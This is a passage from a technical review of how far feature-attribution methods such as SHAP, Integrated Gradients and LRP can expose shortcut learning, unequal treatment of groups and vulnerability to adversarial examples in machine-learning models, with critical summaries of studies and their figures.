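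The cause-for-concern measure applies to an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that attributions don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The numbers alone support this only for guided backpropagation, whose maps looked much the same for both models. For the other three methods, the maps were only weakly similar. But the engineer has only one model, so she can't make this comparison. Even if she noticed something odd in the maps, she couldn't tell from images without a tag that a tag was the reason.

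Blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. The known-signal measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned in advance about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the spurious model:

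| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more hesitant, but the typical participant still didn't reject the model, even after a warning. Only the concept scores led people to reject it, and only among those who knew what to look for. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a tag, for which the user has supplied example images.

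### Watermarks that carry no information

Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms in models that had never learned the cue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more closely by varying whether a watermark in the training data helped distinguish cats from dogs. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

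The table shows how well models trained on each version performed on all three. The scores are the probability that a model ranks a random pair of one dog and one cat correctly, so 0.5 is chance:

| Watermark in training | Tested: informative | Tested: uninformative | Tested: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

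Models trained with an informative watermark performed worse when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs, so they had clearly learned a shortcut. If attributions can find shortcuts, they should give the watermark much more importance in these models than in the others.

To test this, Clark and colleagues divided the average pixel importance in the watermarked area by the average across the whole image. For Integrated Gradients on watermarked cat photographs, the ratio was 1.89 for models that had learned the shortcut and 1.72 for models trained with an uninformative watermark. It was highest, at 2.44, for models trained without watermarks. On the same photographs without a watermark, all three ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2.

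The other methods, which included Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP, gave broadly similar results. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the models compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also gave the watermark's area more weight when the watermark was present.

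They then repeated the experiment with inverted colours, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the models were just as accurate. But for Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except in models trained without watermarks.

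This makes sense because Integrated Gradients, when the baseline is zero, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. Inverting the colours changes a bright pixel's value from 0.9 to 0.1, so a gradient of the same size produces a score one-ninth as large. The inversion also changed the baseline from a black picture to a white one. Part of what Clark and colleagues call salience is therefore an effect of the baseline, which an analyst can choose.

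Another experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the data, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. Models trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with class. Yet every method except Deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation) assigned importance to the lightness channel mostly according to how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the model had learned.

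### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on the test image and very little on the model, but their evidence is weaker than it looks.

They took the absolute value of every score before averaging. Suppose two watermark pixels each score +0.4 for "dog" in a model that has learned the shortcut, and score +0.4 and −0.4 in a model that has not. The average absolute score is 0.4 in both models, but the signed scores sum to 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. A shortcut should push the output consistently towards one class, and taking absolute values discards the direction of that push.

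Some of the importance in the other models may also be faithful. A watermark changes the pixels it covers, which can disturb a model that has never seen one, and those models did perform worse on watermarked pictures. A model trained with an uninformative watermark may have learned to correct for it. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of the fur plus that of the watermark, and x₂ is the brightness of the watermark alone. Then x₁ − x₂ is the brightness of the fur, so a good model uses x₂ even though x₂ reveals nothing about the animal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can't distinguish it from a shortcut.

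The study also used only small convolutional networks and did not test LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. It ran every method with default settings, and a defender of LRP could object that these are often poor. Pahde and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the horse study, had already proposed searching for better settings in 2023. Clark and colleagues answer that such a search needs images in which someone has marked the right answer, which auditors rarely have. Tuning a method to highlight cats would also make it less likely to reveal that a model uses something else.

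A highlighted watermark in an attribution map is still not enough to infer a shortcut. The watermark may be highlighted because it disturbs the model, because the model corrects for it, or because of the baseline. The horse study's conclusion holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag directly by cutting it out and pasting it onto a car.

### Cues that are invisible or spread out

Watermarks and tags are easy shortcuts to find because they are visible and occupy a small area. A difference in sharpness or contrast affects the whole image, so inspection by eye fails largely regardless of how good the attribution method is.

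One reason is that attribution divides an effect among the pixels that produce it, so an effect spread over many pixels looks faint. Suppose a hospital tag of 500 pixels raises a model's output by 0.30. If the scores correctly sum to the change in output, each pixel gets an average of 0.0006. If a slight difference in contrast also raises the output by 0.30 but acts evenly on all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, each pixel gets about 0.000006, a hundred times less. A 500-pixel detail that raises the output by only 0.05 would look about 17 times brighter than the contrast, although its effect is one sixth as large.

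A heatmap also shows where a cue is but not what it is. If the model uses the contrast of the lungs, the map highlights the lungs, which a radiologist would find reassuring. Sometimes nobody could recognise the cue even if the map marked it precisely. For example, neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features they themselves would use to do this.

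Describing the input in terms other than pixels can help reveal shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a product's photograph with photographs of flawless ones. An ordinary LRP heatmap mostly highlighted the real defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. When they calculated relevance for frequencies as well as pixels, they found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine detail. They then shrank the photographs with a higher-quality method that smooths out such detail, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector, so that it could no longer use fine detail, largely solved the problem.

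Auditors can also look for shortcuts in the data without using heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models trained to respond to a single cue, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate the X-rays labelled as COVID-19 from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained both sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. Auditors can use these results to decide what to test, but the results don't show that any given diagnostic model used the shortcut.

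### Comparing models over many images

The results of Clark and colleagues also suggest that averaging attributions over many images can reveal more than examining a single image. A ratio of 1.89 is hard to distinguish from 1.72 in one image because the ratios vary so much between images. But the averages over 720 cat photographs have standard errors of only about 0.01, so the difference is clear. An auditor with enough images and a reference model without the shortcut could detect this difference.

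Pooling many maps from a single model is less reliable. When Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern from the maps of 1,440 watermarked images, the pattern showed the watermark regardless of what the model had learned. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports better results for SpRAy on coloured handwritten digits, where the heatmaps formed clear groups for models that had learned a planted cue.

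OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced in December 2025, combines pooling with a comparison of models. It tests whether a model uses a shortcut connected with an attribute such as sex. Besides the model under audit, it needs a baseline model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. The procedure is:

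1. Compute an attribution map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions of each map by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how far the audited model's ranking resembles that of the attribute model, beyond what the baseline model explains.

The last step is needed because any two models of faces will probably agree that the corners of the picture matter least. To remove such agreement, OSCAR predicts the audited model's ranking from the baseline model's with a linear regression and keeps the errors, e_audited. It does the same for the attribute model and correlates the two sets of errors:

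ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

Achara and colleagues tested this on models that detect blond hair in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the training data for the audited models, the label almost always went with one sex. In the face photographs, 9,950 people fitted this pattern, half of them blond women and half men with other hair colours, and only 50 did not. The correlation between label and sex was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

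To check whether sound models would also show a high correlation, the researchers retrained the audited models on data with more and more exceptions, up to 40% of the training set. The correlation fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for the faces. A common alternative, checking whether the attribute can be recovered from a model's internal representation, missed this difference because a model can encode an attribute without using it for the task. For ResNet-50 on faces, a simple classifier could recover the person's sex almost equally well from the most biased model and from the baseline.

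OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. For the face models these were mostly in the lower part of the face. Achara and colleagues used this information to reduce the influence of the suspected regions while the model was running, and measured the accuracy for whichever combination of label and sex the model handled worst:

| Model and data | Before | After | With regions shuffled |
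|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The gain of 54 percentage points in the first row is good evidence that OSCAR had located the shortcut, since weighting the wrong regions produced no gain on average. The chest X-rays showed little or no gain. Their cue seems to be spread over much of the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a faint shadow, so turning down a few regions can't remove it. OSCAR detected this shortcut but gave little information about where it was.

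OSCAR's statistical test may also underestimate how often a correlation would arise by chance, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. But most of the experiments used Grad-CAM, whose map for ResNet-50 has only 49 cells before enlargement, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. OSCAR also needs the images to be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body each time.

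OSCAR's largest restriction is that it requires the attribute's label for every image. Anyone with those labels can also compare accuracy between groups, and that comparison would already have exposed the problem in the ResNet-50 face model. OSCAR then helps locate the shortcut. It would not have helped the engineer with the arthritis model unless someone had already recorded which X-rays carried a hospital tag.

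## Whether attributions reveal unequal treatment of groups

When a protected attribute is one of the model's inputs, an auditor can look up its score. If sex has a nonzero marginal SHAP score, changing the recorded sex changes the output for at least some combinations of the other features. That is a good reason to run a counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes every applicant's recorded sex and counts the decisions that change. A nonzero conditional SHAP score doesn't support the same conclusion, because a feature the model ignores can also have one.

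A large attribution score for sex doesn't establish that one sex gets worse outcomes. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, a task that researchers often use as a stand-in for lending or hiring. They then trained a correction to bring the rates of positive predictions for men and women together. In the corrected model, sex and household relationship almost perfectly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. An auditor who rejected any model that relied on sex would therefore reject the corrected model, even though its outcomes are more equal.

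The opposite mistake, taking a score of zero for sex as evidence of equal treatment, is easier to make. Begley and colleagues also retrained the original model with a penalty on the influence of sex. Its score for sex correctly fell to zero because the output no longer depended on that field. But its predictions stayed the same for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women only fell from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The model now used marital status and relationship as proxies for sex.

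### When a proxy does the work

Suppose a model approves an applicant when a feature z equals 1, which is true of 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Group membership isn't an input, so it gets no attribution score, but approval rates still differ by 60 percentage points.

Adding group membership to the list of features doesn't reliably help. Its marginal score would be zero. Its conditional score would pick up this proxy, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the conditional score fails too. Suppose a lender's model gives members of one group a credit score of −1 or +1 with equal probability, and members of the other −2 or +2. The expected credit score is 0 in both groups, so group membership gets a conditional SHAP score of zero for everyone. Yet a lender who approves anyone above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody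 in the first.

An auditor learns more from SHAP by comparing the scores of other features between groups than by looking for a score for group membership itself.

### Dividing a gap among features

If everyone's SHAP scores use the same baseline, completeness means that each applicant's output is a constant c plus the applicant's scores:

f(x) = c + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x)

Averaging this over each group and subtracting removes the constant:

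mean_A(f) − mean_B(f) = Σ_i [mean_A(φ_i) − mean_B(φ_i)]

So the gap between the groups equals the sum, over all features, of the differences in their mean SHAP scores. In the example with z, half of a baseline with equal numbers from both groups is approved, so z's SHAP score is +0.5 for an approved applicant and −0.5 for a refused one. The mean score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B, and the difference is the whole gap of 0.6.

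With more features, the division shows which of them carry the gap. Here is the three-feature loan model applied to two invented groups:

| Feature | Deduction | Group A | Group B | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.01 per $2,000 below $40,000 | Average shortfall $4,000 | Average shortfall $8,000 | 0.020 |
| Debt | 0.12 above $10,000 | 30% of applicants | 40% of applicants | 0.012 |
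| Neighbourhood | 0.03 in the east | 10% of applicants | 60% of applicants | 0.015 |
| Total | | | | 0.047 |

Living in the east counts against an applicant only a quarter as much as high debt does, but it contributes more to the gap between the groups because they live in different places. Someone who ranks features by the average size of their attribution scores could easily miss this.

Begley and colleagues arrive at the same quantities by defining a Shapley value for the gap itself. They point out the practical advantage that the sum of the scores can't shrink unless the gap does, even if a developer retrains the model to move scores from sex to its proxies, as they do in an experiment.

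The SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates 10,000 loan applicants and divides the gap between men's and women's predicted risk among the model's input features. The simulated men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap comes from an error the tutorial introduces. When the data understate women's incomes by up to $30,000, the model rates women as riskier, and the division correctly assigns the gap to income.

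In another case, the training labels record too few defaults by women, and the data also understate women's job history. A "brand X purchase score", which is correlated with sex, lets the model pick up the error in the labels, and this makes women look safer. Their shorter recorded job histories make them look riskier. There is no measurable gap overall, but dividing it among the features shows two large effects in opposite directions. Women who don't shop at brand X still look riskier because of their understated job history, but the purchase score doesn't offset this.

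### What the division leaves out

Dividing the gap requires knowing each applicant's group, even when the model doesn't use it. The gap must also be in the quantity the auditor cares about. The tutorial uses log-odds, a rescaled probability, and a gap in average log-odds is not a gap in approval rates. In the example with credit scores of ±1 and ±2, the average scores are equal, so dividing their gap would reveal nothing. An auditor interested in approvals should compute SHAP for the decision itself.

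Error rates can't be inferred from approval rates. If the people with z = 1 are exactly those who would repay, the model that uses z makes no mistakes in either group. If instead half of each group would repay, regardless of z, the model refuses 20% of the reliable applicants in group A and 80% of those in group B. The SHAP scores are the same in both cases. To divide a gap in error rates among features, the auditor has to compare only people who would repay, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

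Attributions also don't show what caused the gap. If women in the SHAP tutorial really earned less, the attributions would divide the gap among the features in the same way as when the data understate women's incomes. The tutorial suggests adding sex to the model as a diagnostic. In the simulation with two errors, the part of the gap due to faulty labels then moves from the brand X score to sex, while the part due to job history stays where it was. The diagnostic works here because the simulated men and women default equally often. In real data, the part attributed to sex would also include any real difference in default rates that the other features missed.

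The division also doesn't show whether a feature is a justified basis for lending. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing how much each feature adds to accuracy with how much it adds to the gap. On the census records, marital status added the most to accuracy and was also a major source of the gap. The comparison shows the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Fairness tests built on Shapley values

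Mougan and colleagues go further and define fairness in terms of the scores. They say that a model gives equal treatment if its SHAP scores have the same distribution in every group. By completeness, equal distributions of scores imply equal distributions of outputs, but the reverse doesn't hold. If income adds 1 point and savings subtract 1 point for everyone in group A, and the effects are swapped in group B, everyone gets the same output even though the scores differ between the groups.

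Their test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP scores for people outside the training data, leaving out any score for the protected attribute.
2. Train a second classifier to predict each person's group from the scores.
3. Measure on further data how often it ranks a random pair of people from different groups correctly. If the scores are independent of group, the result should be close to 0.5.
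4. If it does better than chance, examine which scores it relied on.

A result above chance does not prove that the model treats the groups differently, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis from June 2026 that includes this work, concludes that it does. In the example with income and savings, the model could be applying one formula to everyone, and the two groups could have different finances. The inspector would flag almost any lending model for unequal treatment in a society where incomes differ between groups.

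*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a condition that avoids this problem. It requires explanations to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same task-relevant features. In the paper's example, two loan applicants differ only in group and both get loans, but one loses more points for the same debt. Violating this condition is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by unequal treatment. However, someone has to decide which features are relevant, and people would disagree about proxies such as neighbourhood.

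Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, extend the approach to error rates. They first treat the groups as the players in a Shapley calculation and then divide each group's value among the features. Their test for a gap between groups is a standard comparison of two proportions, so the Shapley value doesn't help detect a gap, but it adds a breakdown by feature and a significance test for each one.

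On the census records, their model identified high earners less often among women than among men. The gap was 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 28. They divided it using the Shapley value and four related rules. Three of the rules give these shares, where a negative share means that the feature narrowed the gap:

| Feature | Shapley | Equal Surplus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
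| Age | 89% | 170% | 54% |
| Education | 14% | −32% | 17% |
| Hours worked | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| Marital status | −61% | −83% | −8% |

All three assign the most responsibility to age, but the amounts they assign differ widely. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle this by taking a majority vote among the five rules on whether each feature matters. A vote shows which findings hold when the rule changes, but it can't show that any of the rules is correct.

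Marital status narrows the gap here, but Begley and colleagues found that it widened a gap in the same census data. The studies used different models and features, and one measured missed high earners while the other measured positive predictions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding such as "marital status causes the bias" under one fairness measure will hold under another.

### Identity words and hate speech

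An auditor can easily compare attributions with counterfactual tests in language models, because one word can be swapped for another. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five models that classify comments as hate speech or not. The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish).

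For each prediction, they recorded the attribution score of the identity word, or the largest such score if there were several. They also replaced the word with the words for the other groups and measured how far the predicted probability moved:

unfairness = |f(x) − average of f(x with another group's word)|

If attributions reveal biased predictions, attribution scores should correlate with measured bias. Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of common explanation methods. Occlusion did best on BERT, an older and smaller type of language model. On Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the best methods were gradient, gradient times input and the related method DeepLift. All three did best only when the token's embedding scores were combined with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Most of these correlations were statistically significant.

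The same methods did considerably worse with the mean of the embedding scores, where positive and negative scores cancel. Wang and colleagues add that the mean works only if the method gets the direction of each word's effect right, which the L2 norm doesn't require. Occlusion's success is less surprising, since removing the identity word is nearly the same test as swapping it.

The best scores separated biased from unbiased predictions well. When the researchers sorted 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on race by the L2 norm of the gradient, swapping the identity word changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, with average changes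 of 4.42 points for the 399 predictions it flagged and 2.35 for the others. Both judges are much weaker than the best current models, so the comparison may not hold for those.

The researchers next tested whether attributions could identify the fairest of several models. For BERT, the candidates were the original model and six versions trained to reduce bias; for Qwen3-4B, they were four different prompts. The researchers ranked the candidates by the average size of the identity words' scores on a few hundred comments, and compared this ranking with one based on the average effect of swapping words on a separate test set. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring the effect of swapping words on the same few hundred comments. For the chat models, measuring that effect directly ranked the candidates perfectly, though this is easier with only four candidates.

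Wang and colleagues suggest that attributions failed here because methods for reducing bias also change how a model responds to attribution. For instance, a model whose output is saturated has small gradients everywhere, so identity words get low scores whether or not the model is fair. This matters less when comparing predictions from one model, because they share roughly the same scale.

Attributions did help during training. The researchers added a penalty on the identity words' scores to the quantity that training minimises:

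L = L_task + α · L_debias

This reduced several measures of bias, most consistently the differences between groups in the share of hate speech the model missed, with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues had found that such penalties could make models less fair. Wang and colleagues think the results differ because they chose the strength of the penalty, α, using measured fairness as well as accuracy, while Dimanov and colleagues used accuracy alone. This also explains how attributions could help reduce bias despite failing to identify the fairest model, since Wang and colleagues used them to guide changes to the model but measured fairness directly when choosing which version to keep.

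Penalising attribution scores during training can make them less useful for detecting bias. After training with a penalty on attention scores, attention became much worse at revealing the bias that remained, but occlusion and most of the L2 methods still revealed it.

The scores offer an auditor only a modest practical gain, because both they and the swap require a list of identity words, and the swap measures the effect directly. Neither method would expose a model that penalises a dialect. A model that is insensitive to identity words can still have unequal error rates. When the researchers trained BERT on extra comments with the identity words swapped, the average effect of swapping race words fell from 3.2 points to 0.5, but the difference in missed hate speech between comments about Black and white people grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

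### Direct and indirect effects in mortgage decisions

Attribution scores for race have another limit when race affects the other features. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) studied 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. A direct effect of race is a difference in refusals between applicants with the same finances. An indirect effect works through finances, for example if discrimination in housing or wages leaves Black applicants with more debt relative to their income.

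The study defines the two effects with hypothetical refusal rates Y(race, finances):

direct = Y(Black, white applicants' finances) − Y(white, white applicants' finances)

indirect = Y(Black, Black applicants' finances) − Y(Black, white applicants' finances)

"White applicants' finances" means finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. For comparison, Rajamanickam trained a classifier to predict refusals from race, finances and neighbourhood, and computed SHAP scores for it:

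| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of race | 7.9 | |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| SHAP score for race | 0.8 | |

The debt-to-income ratio accounts for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4, and the loan-to-value ratio for 0.7.

The SHAP score for race leaves out its indirect effect through finances because the classifier takes financial features as separate inputs, and SHAP attributes that effect to them. Anyone who took 0.8 points as the total effect of race would be badly wrong. Splitting the gap among features by their mean SHAP scores would have shown that much of it runs through finances, but not whether race contributed to the financial differences.

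Rajamanickam also concludes that SHAP understates the direct effect, but the evidence for this is weak. The direct effect also holds finances fixed, so the credit given to finances doesn't explain why 0.8 is lower than 1.9. The two figures come from different statistical models, and 0.8 lies well inside the interval for the direct effect.

The causal estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that, among applicants from similar neighbourhoods, no unmeasured factor is linked to both race and refusal, or to both race and finances. By the study's calculation, a factor associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68 could explain away the direct effect. Another is that race does not affect where applicants live, which is doubtful in a segregated state. Rajamanickam acknowledges that dropping this assumption would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct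 one.

The study also claims that hidden causes of both finances and refusals do not distort its results. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation uses refusal rates among applicants who happen to have certain finances. If white applicants with a given debt ratio have more family wealth, and wealth helps them get a loan, the calculation counts part of the effect of wealth as a direct effect of race.

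A separate problem is that the dataset doesn't contain credit scores. The study inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the lenders' stated reasons for refused ones. It therefore treats the scores as a cause of the lending decision even though it derived them partly from that decision. The study makes a good case for separating the two kinds of effect, but its figure of 1.9 points is too fragile to use as the correct answer when judging SHAP.

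### Finding the decisions that changed

An auditor may also want to know which individual decisions would have been different without the protected attributes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compared ways of finding these decisions. The study trained simple models on the census records and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk assessments. Neither dataset is about hiring, but the study treated the models as if they were screening job candidates.

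On the census records, the protected attributes were sex, race and being aged 40 or over. A decision counted as changed if it flipped when Barach set all three to baseline values, which happened in 8.0% of cases. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a changed decision above an unchanged one:

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score under the counterfactual test | 0.963 |
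| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The last method adds up the sizes of all the attribution scores and calculates what share belongs to protected attributes. It did much worse than guessing because it ignores the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50. For a candidate who scores 20, protected attributes might account for 4 of the 8 points of attribution, a share of 50%, but removing their effect would still leave the candidate far below the cut-off. A candidate who scores 47 might lose 5 points to protected attributes out of 50 points of attribution, a share of only 10%, but would be accepted without that loss.

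This is evidence against only one way of summarising attributions. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the features, the protected attributes' signed SHAP values add up to exactly the change that the counterfactual test measures. Barach's comparison also favours the counterfactual test, because that test defines which decisions count as changed.

Only 0.9% of decisions were refusals that would have become acceptances, and the remaining 7.1% were acceptances that would have become refusals. This is odd because, according to the study, the baseline gives everyone the values of the advantaged group. The study also reports that protected attributes raised men's scores by an average of 7.5 points relative to that baseline. The calculation may have used average values instead, in which case "changed" includes many people who benefited from their sex, race or age.

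The test can still help reviewers find candidates who were wrongly refused in this sense. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of these candidates, compared with 6% if they worked through the disadvantaged groups.

The accompanying explanations are less reliable. One candidate scored 28.1 with their actual values and 66.3 with baseline values, a difference of about 38 points. The explanation attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of only 21.5. It comes from a linear approximation of the model and leaves out more than a third of the effect, which a completeness check would have revealed.

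Even a correct test of the named attributes does not account for proxies. Before any correction, women's acceptance rate on the census records was 0.078 times men's. Reversing every changed decision raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the study classed as merit but which correlate with the protected attributes.

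### Explanations that fit some groups worse

Attributions can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Researchers usually study this with methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one, and measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the two make the same prediction. Suppose fidelity is 95% for a group of 900 people and 80% for a group of 100. The average over all 1,000 people is 93.5%, which overstates fidelity for the smaller group by 13.5 points.

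*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes two measures of unequal fidelity: the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average, and the mean difference between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), which introduced both, found fidelity differences of up to 7% between subgroups on four common datasets. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below the average. The 2022 paper identifies indirect use of group information in the explanations as an important contributor.

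*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared the fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity of six explanation methods on three datasets. These qualities were more likely to differ between groups when the model was complex and non-linear, and more likely to differ with SHAP and Integrated Gradients than with some other methods.

This matters for an audit because a simple approximation can easily miss a rule that harms a small group. If a loan model deducts points only from self-employed applicants in the east, an approximation fitted to all applicants can omit the deduction and still match the model for almost all of them. Its fidelity would be lowest for the applicants the rule affects, so an auditor needs to see fidelity separately for each group before taking a low attribution score for neighbourhood as reassuring.

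## Whether attributions expose vulnerabilities to attack

Attributions help more with finding vulnerability to adversarial examples than with finding backdoors, provided the auditor looks at the total size of the gradients rather than the heatmap. Adversarial examples lie close to inputs the model handles correctly, so an auditor can start looking from ordinary data, whereas a backdoor may leave no sign until the trigger appears.

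### Adding up the gradients

A gradient measures the effect of changing one feature slightly, but an attacker can change all of them at once. If no feature may move by more than ε, the largest possible change in the output is approximately:

max change ≈ ε · Σ_i |∂f(x)/∂x_i|

The absolute values are needed because in the worst case every feature moves in the harmful direction, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same relation for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

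A linear image model might take 10,000 pixels as input and give each a weight of 0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the output by 0.0001, too little to notice. Changing every pixel by 0.01 so that their effects add up moves the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the output would typically change by only about 0.01, so a test with random noise would make the model look safe.

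A heatmap hides this weakness because no pixel stands out. Compare a second linear model that uses only ten pixels:

| Model | Gradient map | Sum of absolute gradients | Largest change for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pixels of weight 0.01 | Uniform | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 pixels of weight 1, the rest 0 | Ten bright dots | 10 | 0.1 |

The output of the model whose map has the bright dots can move only a tenth as far, even though that map looks more worrying. Adding up signed gradients would not show how far an output can move either. If half of the 10,000 weights were −0.01, the signed sum would be zero, but the output could still move by 1.0.

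Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that a model needs no unusual properties to have adversarial examples. Their linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images, but 99% when every pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. A person could not recognise any connection between the pattern of changes and the shapes of the digits, so looking at the pattern would not have warned anyone of the vulnerability.

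Larger images make the mismatch worse. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many standard networks, before training, the sum of absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Doubling an image's height and width would double the sum but halve the average gradient per pixel. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after training, though strong penalties on the gradients weakened it. Gradients also differed greatly between training and test images, so an auditor should measure the sum on images the model has not trained on.

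The sum's importance depends on how far the output is from the decision threshold. A possible change of 1.0 is harmless if the output is 5 above the threshold, but serious if the output is only 0.5 above it.

### When the gradients mislead

A small sum does not prove that a model is robust, because gradients describe the model's behavior only immediately around an input. Suppose the refused loan applicant had debts of $10,001 instead of $15,000. The gradient for debt would still be zero, but paying off one dollar would raise the output from 0.45 to 0.57 and reverse the decision.

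Some defences make a network's gradients small or useless without removing the weakness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say these defences give a false sense of security, and cite work by Athalye and others that defeated the leading ones. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) found that SHAP values can expose some weaknesses that plain gradients miss in such cases.

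Researchers disagree about how well a linear approximation fits real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the regions where they are exactly linear, and found that adversarial directions crossed more of these regions than random directions. That contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient closely matched the damage they measured. Both results can hold, because a function made of many short linear pieces can still keep roughly to its initial slope. The summed gradient is a useful warning sign, but an auditor who needs a figure for a particular model should measure its error rate under attack.

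### Clean saliency maps

The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier often looks like noise. If the classifier is trained on adversarial examples, its map tends to show the outline of the object. However, a clean map is not enough to show that a model is robust.

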